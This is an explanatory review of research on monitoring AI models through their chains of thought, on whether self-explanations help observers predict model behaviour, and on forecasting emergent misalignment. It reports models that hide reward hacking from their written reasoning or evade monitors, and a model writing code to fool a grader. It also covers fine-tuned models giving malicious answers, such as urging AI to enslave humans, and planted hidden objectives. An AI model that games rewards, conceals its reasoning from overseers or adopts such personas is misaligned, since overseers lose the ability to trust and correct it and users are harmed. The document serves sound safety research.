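A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can be informative without being complete. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, calls chain-of-thought monitoring imperfect but promising. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that checking a model's chain of thought for misbehavior can be far more effective than checking only its actions and outputs.

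The best reason to expect written reasoning to be more revealing on hard tasks is that models can't do some of them without writing. Most language models can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps before producing the next piece of text. If a task needs more, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, just as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. Following a hint takes almost no work, so tests of whether models mention the hints they use examine them where they have the least need to write anything down. A model would probably find it much harder to leave out a plan to get around a complicated security system.

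*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes why a model gave an answer from what steps it took. A task may require an agent to write out the commands it will run without requiring it to explain why it chose that approach. Overseers usually need to know the agent's motive as well as its steps to predict how it will behave in a new situation.

### How much visible reasoning still reveals

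Models' need to write out their reasoning offers less protection as they improve. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. For chains of thought, researchers watch in particular how well models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what the written reasoning contains.

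In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought, and called this good news. By November, its researchers were less optimistic. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, found that models reason better without writing out their steps when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give them more control over what they write. Wang and colleagues call the abilities to reason without writing and to control what is written imperfect measures of how well models can be monitored, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

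The AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion from its tests of unreleased models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. In one of the institute's measurements, described in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out its work, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. OpenAI also found in its own tests that Astra is harder to monitor. According to its system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehavior than those of earlier models.

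An overseer who learned to trust chains of thought by reading those of older models may trust a newer model's too much, because its reasoning may look just as clear while covering a smaller share of what produced the answer.

Developers' choices affect the trend too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a Google safety document on a small experiment in which training put direct pressure on the chain of thought. The experiment tracked reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end, and signs of hacking became more common. In a comparable run without that pressure, the share stayed about the same.

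Training can also make a model's chain of thought easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its chain of thought helps predict its output, which is closer to what overseers need than reasoning that merely sounds right. The method was tested on three models whose chains of thought had become less monitorable, for instance because earlier training had compressed them or taught the model to evade a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. The method might not work as well on a frontier model that can solve hard problems without writing anything down, because such a model has less need to put its real reasoning into the text.

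## Do explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next?

An incomplete explanation may still be good enough to predict a model's behavior. To test this, researchers show an observer a model's answer to one input and ask what the model will answer when the input changes. The observer predicts first without the model's explanation and then with it, and the researchers run the model on the changed input to check both predictions. Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's output on new or changed inputs. The observer is often another AI model, because using people is slower and more expensive.

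An explanation can score well on this test by being informative, even if it describes bad conduct. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model whose explanation is that it refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". This is a poor rule, since the model would turn away history students and help anyone who wrote "explosive device" instead. But if the explanation is accurate, an overseer who reads it knows which requests the model will mishandle.

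The basic measure is

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

Observers who already predict well have little room to improve, so Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

A normalized gain of 1 means that the explanations made prediction perfect, 0 means that they did not help, and a negative value means that they made predictions worse. For example, observers predicted the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 correctly 72.50 percent of the time without its explanations and 82.05 percent of the time with them, a gain of 9.55 percentage points. Without the explanations, the observers were wrong 27.50 percent of the time. The normalized gain is therefore 9.55 / 27.50 ≈ 0.35, so the explanations removed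 about 35 percent of the errors.

The normalized figure becomes unreliable when observers predict almost perfectly without explanations. If they already get 98 of 100 predictions right, one more correct prediction produces a normalized gain of 50 percent.

### Eighteen models explain their verdicts

The best evidence that explanations help comes from an experiment by Mayne and colleagues. They used seven public datasets on subjects including heart disease, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. For example, a model might read that a man in his forties has chest pain and normal blood pressure, predict whether he has heart disease, and explain its answer. The changed input was usually the record of another real patient from the same dataset who differed in one or two features, such as age. Using real records avoided the medically impossible patients that invented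 edits can produce.

The experiment covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, which newer models have since surpassed. Five AI models acted as observers for 7,000 pairs of inputs. Each of the 18 models' explanations improved the observers' average accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11.0 to 36.5 percent in normalized terms. Larger Qwen 3 models produced more useful explanations than smaller ones, but size made no consistent difference among the proprietary models.

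The normalized gain varied widely by subject. It was 42.8 percent for diabetes but only 6.0 percent for the moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made the observers' predictions worse. The observers made about 30 percent more errors with Gemma 3 12B's explanations of its moral choices than without them.

In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car hit four men or make it swerve into four women. It let the car continue and explained that, with equal numbers at risk, it would follow the principle of not intervening. An observer relying on that explanation would have predicted the same choice when the researchers swapped the men and women, but GPT-5.2 then made the car swerve into the men.

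Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers make the wrong prediction after reading it. For the ten models they list, this happened in 5.8 to 15.1 percent of cases. These figures probably overstate the harm somewhat, because they include any cases the observers would have gotten wrong without the explanation.

Randomness in the models' answers also explains some of the remaining errors. An observer that always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached a normalized gain of 77.8 percent for Qwen3-32B and 91.0 percent for Gemma 3 27B. The real observers reached about 35 percent for both, so most of the shortfall has some other cause.

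The models' stated confidence gave some indication of which explanations to rely on. Explanations raised accuracy by 11.9 points when the model reported high confidence and by 4.5 points when it reported low confidence. Surprisingly, the low-confidence answers were right more often, 68 percent of the time compared with 57 percent for the high-confidence ones. The link between confidence and useful explanations was consistent in the proprietary models but not in the smaller open ones.

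Explanations also became less useful as the new input differed more from the explained one. Mayne and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on inputs that differed in up to one, three or five features, and the normalized gain fell each time the limit rose. This is a concern for overseers, who often have to predict behavior in situations that differ from the explained one in many ways.

### Whose explanation is it?

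A good explanation of an answer might help an observer regardless of its source. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Normalized gain with its own explanations | Normalized gain with another family's explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
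| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, and Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The advantage is statistically clear but small. About nine-tenths of the gain remained when another model wrote the explanations, so most of it came from something a capable model could supply without access to how the first one decided. An overseer who predicts a model's behavior better after reading its self-explanation therefore can't conclude that the explanation described the model's real reasons.

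Any explanation may help partly by giving observers a reason to expect the same answer again. When a model kept its answer, observers without an explanation wrongly predicted a change 17 to 39 percent of the time, compared with 12 to 20 percent for observers with one. A reminder that models often keep their answers might have produced some of this reduction.

Explanations can correct an observer's mistaken expectations about a model. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked models general-knowledge questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and then asked altered versions. AI observers often assumed that a model would repeat its first answer. Explanations usually made them less likely to assume this, by as much as 30 percentage points in cases where GPT-4's first answer had been wrong.

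### Stronger observers and human ones

Explanations help stronger observers less than weaker ones. In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy as an observer from 65.0 to 76.9 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4 to 84.2 percent. Gemini predicted better without explanations than Qwen did with them. Hong and Roth found the same pattern, with average gains of 30 to 32 points for a weaker AI observer and 15 to 16 for a stronger one.

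Explanations helped people much less. Hong and Roth had 28 volunteers predict how GPT-4 would answer the altered questions. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 without explanations to 4.38 with them on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. That is a normalized gain of about 5 percent, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance.

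This is the most direct evidence so far that explanations can inflate people's confidence in their forecasts of a model's behavior, not just in its individual answers. But it comes from a small study of an old model. The volunteers also seem to have answered the same questions in both rounds, so some of their added confidence may have come from seeing the questions a second time.

The volunteers' written comments suggest that they predicted best when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question, and worse when a persuasive detail turned out not to matter. One volunteer inferred from an explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of how explanations can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

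The gap between people and AI observers makes it risky to substitute one for the other. On the questions that people answered, the AI observer matched their predictions only about 60 percent of the time. The AI observers could also apparently decline to guess, so some of their large gains may come from declining less often.

AI observers can score well without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked AI observers to predict how a smaller model would classify texts, such as biographies by profession. The smaller model had misclassified half the test cases, so an observer that always gave the correct answer would have scored 50 percent. On several datasets, observers that knew only the task and the category names scored above 70 percent, so they must have predicted at least 40 percent of the smaller model's mistakes without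 seeing any of its answers. Giving them explanations changed few of their predictions.

One remedy is to hide the category names behind labels such as "Class_1", so that the observer has to learn from the explanations. But Poché and colleagues found that the highest-scoring "explanation" then only revealed which category each label stood for, and provided no information about how the model decided. Automated tests can therefore overrate an explanation that only reveals what the labels mean. They can also underrate a good explanation when the observer doesn't need it. With visible names, the clearest gains came from categories that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the observers had more to learn.

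### What an explanation has to contain

The form of an explanation also matters. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-5 mini predict how three small models would answer a second question about a Wikipedia passage. GPT-5 mini saw the model's answer to a first question and one of several kinds of explanation. The table gives the change in the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

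| Explanation of the first answer | Change in exact matches, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Chain of thought | +18.4 to +24.0 |
| Most influential sentence in the passage | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| Reasons the model gave after answering | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Influential text, reworded by an AI | +1.7 to +2.4 |
| Most influential single word | −1.1 to +0.6 |

Rewording the evidence in smoother prose removed most of its value, so fluency is not a sign that an explanation will help readers predict what a model will do. The chain of thought helped most, but largely because it contained facts about the passage. One question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the chain of thought included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. GPT-5 mini then correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

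A remark like that helps predict how any careful reader of the passage would respond. When Hong and Roth used the chain of thought from Meta's Llama 3 to predict the other two models, the gain was still 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 when they predicted Llama 3 itself. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore did not depend on how Llama 3 in particular reasons.

No single explanation format is best in every setting. Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen 3 models' chains of thought, which averaged 722 words, were less useful than the 135-word explanations the models wrote for users. Hong and Roth found almost no difference between the two formats on general-knowledge questions. A long chain of thought may help when it happens to mention the subject of the next question, but otherwise it may make the few reasons that matter harder to find.

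An earlier benchmark, *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), was designed to prevent observers from succeeding through general knowledge. Its yes-or-no questions have no objectively right answer and cover 12 topics related to safety, such as power seeking and harmful requests. GPT-4 saw a model's answers to ten similar questions, with or without explanations, and estimated how likely the model was to say yes to a new question. Some of the new questions contained details absent from the earlier ones.

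None of the four kinds of explanation reliably helped GPT-4 predict what either model would do. Its average error, where 0 is perfect, was 0.10 without explanations and 0.09 to 0.10 with them for one model, and 0.08 without and 0.08 to 0.10 with them for the other. GPT-4 did predict better when Mills and colleagues gave it explanations they knew to be true, so it was able to use good explanations. The two models it was predicting were small even for 2023, and larger ones might have explained their behavior better.

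### Predicting the effect of an edit

Overseers are most likely to want an explanation when a model does something unexpected. Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE to find such behavior and test what causes it. The randomNum error is one example it found. CHIVE has a model answer thousands of prompts, mostly from real users' conversations, 30 times each. A Claude model then reads the answers, flags anything unexpected, and writes a yes-or-no question for checking whether a single answer shows the behavior.

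An AI agent then proposes causes and tests them, typically by making 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, the original model answers another 30 times, and a separate AI model counts how often the behavior occurs. Finally, an AI judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and CHIVE discards the weaker investigations.

The observer judges claims drawn from the investigations. Each claim is that a particular edit would change the rate of the behavior by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues labeled a claim true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it had changed it by at most 15, and left out the results in between. The false claims are hard to dismiss because each describes an edit that the agent chose to try.

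Claude Opus 4.8 read each conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also make up to five queries to one of three activation-reading tools, but it could not run the edit itself. The main score is the probability that the observer rates a random true claim above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the scores for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, with two other AI models as observers for comparison:

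| Observer | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved accuracy over reading the conversation alone, and two made Gemini clearly less accurate. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 percent on false ones. Its overall accuracy was about 73.5 percent without the tool and 71.5 percent with it.

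The result held for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and for different numbers of queries. Claude Fable 5 worked overnight to improve how the observer used each tool, without success. Removing the filters that had excluded vague or unrepeatable causes did not change the conclusion.

### Why the tools did not help

The tools' output almost always described both the feature the edit would change and the behavior in question, but almost never connected them. Among 479 claims whose edit changed the behavior, the natural-language autoencoder's output stated the cause for only 3 (0.6 percent). The observer had to guess causes from which ideas appeared near each other.

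Weaker clues were more common. For 47 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones, a second AI judge found at least one clue that supported the proposed cause. If true and false claims are equally common, finding such a clue raises the probability that the claim is true from 50 to about 61 percent. But an observer could usually get the same information from the conversation. Adding the clues to the observer's estimates improved its score by only 0.001.

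The tool's output did influence the observer, sometimes for the better. In one case, Gemma wrongly explained a piece of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimizations. The tool's descriptions repeated that idea and never mentioned the surrounding code, so the observer correctly concluded that Gemma had memorized the association and would make the same mistake if the surrounding code were removed.

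In another case, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that setting stopped the behavior. But xqc is a famous streamer, and the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers. The observer had leaned toward the right answer before using the autoencoder, but afterward it concluded that the setting didn't matter.

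When the natural-language autoencoder led Opus to change its answer, more than 80 percent of the changes were toward predicting that the edit would have no effect. Opus may have treated the lack of a stated cause as evidence that there was none, a mistake a human overseer could easily make too.

Some researchers defend these tools as a source of ideas about causes, which other methods can then test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed a cause. They gave two older Claude models only a description of each behavior and asked for possible causes. For each case, the models' first three guesses included the cause at least 60 percent of the time. The tool may have confirmed those causes, but investigators probably didn't need it to think of them.

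Anthropic uses similar tools when it writes system cards, often to study more sophisticated behavior, such as a model writing code to fool a grader. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a model may represent such behavior more distinctly than it does a coding mistake, so the tools could be more useful there. They still recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as "suggestive evidence". They also note that most system card studies don't report what someone would have concluded from the transcript alone, so readers can't tell how much the tools added.

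### Why the studies disagree

The difference between the tasks is a more likely reason for the contrast with Mayne and colleagues' results than the difference between self-explanations and activation-reading tools. Karvonen and colleagues also tested self-explanations from two Qwen models on CHIVE's claims, and these didn't help any of five AI observers. A model that judges patients by a short list of features can hardly avoid mentioning some that matter, and every changed input alters features on the same list. But an unexpected behavior in a long conversation could depend on almost any phrase, and the model may not recognize that it has made a mistake.

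Mayne and colleagues' own results support this. When they repeated their test with short written scenarios about social stereotypes, the normalized gain was 9.4 percent for Qwen3-32B and 2.9 percent for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35 percent for each in the main experiment. The subject may matter as well as the format, since the gains were also small for the moral dilemmas.

Distance between inputs doesn't explain the contrast as well. Many of CHIVE's edits are tiny, such as renaming two parameters, yet explanations didn't help. Distance may matter more for ALMANACS, with its unfamiliar details. The observer's strength probably explains part of the contrast, because Opus 4.8 could already infer a lot from the conversation. It can't explain all of it, since the strongest observers in Mayne and colleagues' experiment still gained about 5 points.

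How much activation-reading tools help also depends on where a behavior came from. Such tools have clearly helped in auditing exercises, in which researchers fine-tune a model to have a secret, such as a hidden objective, and an investigator tries to discover it. Karvonen and colleagues cite three such studies, by Marks and colleagues, Cywiński and colleagues, and Sheshadri and colleagues.

In one exercise, researchers train a model to keep a word secret. An investigator can often find the word by using a tool to list the concepts active just before the model replies, then looking for one that appears nowhere in the conversation. The secret word stands out because nothing in the conversation accounts for it. In the xqc case, however, the cause was already in the prompt, and the investigator needed to know which of many visible details had mattered.

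Success in an auditing exercise is therefore good evidence that a tool can find hidden content, but weak evidence that it can identify the cause of an ordinary mistake. Even the evidence about hidden content calls for some caution, because results can vary a lot with how the researchers planted the behavior. An overseer who suspects that a model has a hidden objective has more reason to use such a tool than one who wants to know whether rewording an instruction will prevent the next error.

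### Training models to forecast themselves

Training can make models much better at predicting their own behavior. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 of CHIVE's claims and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Each training example paired one of the model's own conversations with a claim about an edit, and the model learned to answer yes or no. On new investigations, both models scored within 0.03 of Opus 4.8, including on conversations from a source not used in their training.

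The training also carried over to planted hints, which it had not included. In one test, a user gave an opinion about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, and the model had to say whether its verdict would change without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B said yes every time. Afterwards, it correctly said yes in 82 percent of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict, and wrongly said yes in 9 percent of the others. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 67 and 12 percent. The larger Qwen model still said yes too rarely, identifying only 11 percent of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict.

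This success does not seem to come from introspection. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behavior as well as Qwen did. But Mayne and colleagues found that models have a small advantage in explaining themselves, and Li and colleagues found such an advantage for the same two models in tests with planted hints. The advantage may exist only on some tasks, or be too small to notice while a model still has much to learn about its general habits.

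Training the Qwen models to write full explanations worked less well. Their explanations became more specific and named edits that would supposedly change the behavior, but these details were often wrong. Weaker AI observers predicted better with these explanations, while the strongest predicted worse than they had from the conversation alone. The models were more useful forecasters when they answered yes-or-no questions about a particular change, and an overseer who can rerun the model can check those answers directly.

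## How well have researchers foreseen AI behavior that they later explained?

Researchers rarely write down what they expect before they run an experiment, so there is little direct evidence of how well they foresee AI behavior. The best-documented case is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples begins to behave badly in many unrelated ways. Nobody seems to have predicted it before a research team found it in early 2025. Researchers have since proposed several explanations, some of which yield testable predictions.

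### A side effect of insecure code

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each example, a user asked for ordinary code and the reply contained an undisclosed security flaw. As intended, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. But it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humans, and one advised a user who was tired of her husband to consider hiring a hitman. On eight selected questions, 20 percent of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time after the same training.

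The team found this partly by accident. Jan Betley has explained that they had trained the models for an earlier project on whether models can report their own habits. The models rated themselves as poorly aligned with human values, so the team checked whether they were. These self-reports led the researchers to a problem they had not thought of, which is a reason to keep asking models such questions.

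Betley and colleagues then varied the training examples. Training on secure code did not cause the problem, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had asked for, for instance to teach a computer security class. They therefore proposed that the apparent intent behind the code mattered, not just the code. They formed this hypothesis after seeing the results, so testing it required new experiments.

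### What researchers expected

Before publishing, the team asked researchers who had not seen the results to judge how surprising each item on a long list of possible findings would be. The list mixed the real findings with other plausible ones. Owain Evans, who supervised the research, reported that the respondents found the real ones highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. He adds in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that he knows of no theory that had predicted the result.

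Evans calls it "a little survey", and its weight is hard to judge because neither the Nature paper nor its supplement reports how many people responded, how the team chose them, or what ratings they gave. Ratings of surprise are also less informative than probabilities. Someone who gave the result a 10 percent chance and someone who gave it a 0.1 percent chance might both call it highly surprising, although the second person's forecast was much worse. It would also help to know how respondents rated the rest of the list, because people may call any dramatic finding surprising.

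The survey is still better evidence than anyone's memory, because the respondents didn't know the outcome. After the results were announced, some people online said they had expected them all along. One wrote that broader misalignment seemed a fairly straightforward result of training a model to undermine its users and, when told about the survey, disagreed with the researchers who had taken part. Some of these people may have expected the results, but few had written down a prediction, and the participants in Slovic and Fischhoff's experiment also found results less surprising once they knew them.

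A similar change appears in the referees' reports on the paper, which Nature published as a *Peer Review File*. One referee called the finding very surprising. Another called it an "unexpected generalisation effect" in the first report, but wrote in the next round that it "isn't surprising" and seemed "readily explicable". This referee argued mainly from an earlier discovery that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses requests, which meant that training on a narrow dataset could switch off refusals everywhere. But the referee had already mentioned the refusal direction in the first report, so knowing about it hadn't made the finding seem obvious then. The change may not be hindsight bias, though. "Unexpected" could have meant only that the training was not supposed to have this effect, and by the second round the referee was arguing that the paper lacked novelty.

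The refusal explanation also conflicts with one of the paper's comparisons. Models trained on insecure code typically kept refusing openly harmful requests, while giving malicious answers to innocent ones. Models that the researchers had trained to stop refusing helped with harmful requests but did not become broadly misaligned. Anyone who had used the refusal explanation to forecast the experiment would have expected the wrong behavior.

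This one case can't show how often researchers fail to foresee a result. Emergent misalignment became famous because it was unexpected, while experiments with expected results attract little attention. A fair record would include forecasts for every experiment a team ran.

### What the explanations predicted

One early explanation was that fine-tuning on the insecure code had reversed the safety training that developers give to chat models. If so, a base model, which has not had that training, should not become misaligned. That prediction was wrong. When Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the insecure code, it gave misaligned answers at an even higher rate than the chat version. The exact rates mean little, because the base model answered everything with code and the researchers had to place their questions inside a programming task.

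The most popular explanation is that the model takes on a bad persona. Language models learn to imitate many kinds of people from their training text, and a person who slips security flaws into a beginner's code is probably malicious in other ways. Researchers at OpenAI found a "toxic persona" feature that grew stronger during training on insecure code and then became active on unrelated questions. Some reasoning models' chains of thought even included statements that they should adopt a "bad boy persona".

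This explanation implies that other examples of bad character should have the same effect, and many do. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner and colleagues report that three new datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports made small models give misaligned answers 40 percent of the time, up from 6 percent in earlier work. But Anders Woodruff found that training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos, can also cause emergent misalignment. Perhaps the model learns to play a contrarian, but that adds an assumption to the explanation to fit the result.

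Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested a more precise version of the persona explanation. If fine-tuning draws on a persona the model can already represent, the persona should be detectable beforehand, and blocking it should prevent the misalignment. Nadaf had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model read identical answers, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one. The difference in the model's activations formed a similar pattern across four unrelated subjects. Blocking this pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size made no difference. Adding the pattern to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time.

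This is the persona explanation's best success, because Nadaf used it to decide where to look before any fine-tuning. But blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, so it may have kept the model from learning much from the bad examples. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the contrast that had suggested the role of intent. According to the persona explanation, models trained on insecure code should have given misaligned answers more often than models trained on the same kind of code presented as being for a class. Instead, they did so 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent for the models trained on code for a class.

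Another explanation, compatible with the first, is that a broad change is easier to learn than a narrow one. An assistant that sabotages code but is honest and kind about everything else would be an odd character, and the model has probably seen few like it. In a talk on *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans said that training rewards malice in one area while nothing pushes the model to stay aligned elsewhere. This suggests that good examples should limit the damage, and they do. In one study that Betley and colleagues cite, emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75 percent of the code examples were insecure. A little further training on good examples, even from another field, also reduced it.

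However, if being bad at everything is the easiest thing to learn, it is unclear why GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers to most questions, or why insecure code had so little effect on weaker models. Evans suggests that weaker models may not understand what is wrong with the code. This is plausible, but it is another assumption added after the result. He also says that researchers don't have a full explanation.

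### Predicting which questions bring out the bad answers

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is predictable from the training data. Before fine-tuning a model, they measured how far its activations for each of 822 test questions were from its average activations for the training examples. After fine-tuning, another AI model rated how evil the answers were. The closer a question was to the training data, the more evil the answers tended to be. The average rank correlation between distance and evil rating was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that the ratings always fell as distance increased.

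That is a forecast of which questions will bring out the bad behavior, something the persona explanation leaves open. The figure of −0.73 somewhat overstates the forecast's accuracy. Li and colleagues averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the noise, and they reported the layer of each model where the correlation was best. An overseer would have to choose the layer in advance, although many other layers also worked. Distance also failed to predict the effect of rewording a question or adding a few random characters to the end, even though such edits could change the answers a lot. A more elaborate measure did better, but it requires ratings of the fine-tuned model's answers, so nobody could use it before training.

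Li and colleagues also consider their results evidence against a general evil persona. When they instructed models to be evil, distance had no consistent relation to how bad the answers were. But in one of the four models, Olmo, the correlation was about −0.65 after both fine-tuning and the instruction. They have more direct evidence against a single internal cause. Earlier research had found nearly the same "misalignment direction" in models trained on different bad data, and removing it had reduced misalignment. Li and colleagues took the direction from an Olmo model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from 4.5 to 15.3 percent, so an overseer who relied on the earlier explanation to fix that model would have made it worse.

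The size of the effect has also been hard to estimate. The 20 percent rate for GPT-4o came from eight questions that the researchers had selected. On 48 questions that they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 percent. The effect also depends on the format of the training examples as well as their content. When Li and colleagues rewrote examples, for instance by turning medical advice into computer code that gave the same advice, misalignment fell by 52.5 percent on average.

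Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, show how easily such details can produce a false explanation. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to cure the model, and it then resisted the second round of risky advice. This suggested that misalignment is shallow. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched their lengths, the rapid cure largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. They tested only one model and did reproduce the basic form of emergent misalignment, so their results don't show that it is an illusion.

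### Forecasting misalignment from the training data

By September 2026, Chen, Lee and colleagues had assembled more than 5,000 questions for testing forecasts of such experiments, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of bad behavior (*Alignment Forecasting*, 2026). A typical question is whether training GPT-4.1 on business advice that flatters the user will make it more deceptive. To find the answers, the researchers gave each model 200 multiple-choice questions about each behavior before and after training it. The answer counted as yes if the model chose bad options significantly more often after training, and by more than harmless training would explain.

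They tested forecasters on 426 questions about the five strongest models and nine datasets, none of which they had used to build their own method. They scored the forecasts mainly by AUROC, the ranking measure Karvonen and colleagues used, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Leading AI models that read only the question and 100 training examples scored between 0.48 and 0.65. These models could presumably have explained emergent misalignment fluently, since researchers had been publishing about it for a year and a half, but the best of them was only modestly better than guessing. Earlier versions of the fine-tuned models, asked to forecast themselves, scored 0.45.

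Three of the leading models did much better, at 0.72 to 0.76, when they were also given results from weaker models trained on the same data. Chen and colleagues' method reached 0.80 without those results. In their method, an AI agent reads the dataset and writes a report on what is wrong with it, a second AI model turns the report into scores, and a simple statistical formula combines the scores with past rates of misbehavior.

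AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so a forecaster can do well on it with probabilities that are all far too high. The Brier score also tests the probabilities themselves. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the forecast probability and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

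A Brier score means little without a baseline. Always forecasting 50 percent scores 0.25, but there is an easier way to do well when events are uncommon. The answer was yes for 95 of the 426 questions, or about 22 percent, so someone who knew only that rate and forecast it every time would score

0.223 × 0.777 ≈ 0.173.

Chen and colleagues' method scored 0.134. Its skill, meaning its improvement over that baseline, is 1 − 0.134/0.173, or about 23 percent. The same calculation for other forecasters shows where the skill comes from:

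| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score | Improvement over always forecasting 22% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inkling, an open model, with no special training | 0.553 | 0.190 | −10% |
| Inkling, trained on past outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the method's four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 | −19% |
| Past rate of each bad behavior only | 0.713 | 0.153 | 12% |
| Past rate, plus the model's rate before training | 0.736 | 0.148 | 15% |
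| The full method | 0.801 | 0.134 | 23% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the right information and ranked the cases almost as well as the full method. But its probabilities were so poorly calibrated that an overseer would have done better by assigning every case a probability of 22 percent.

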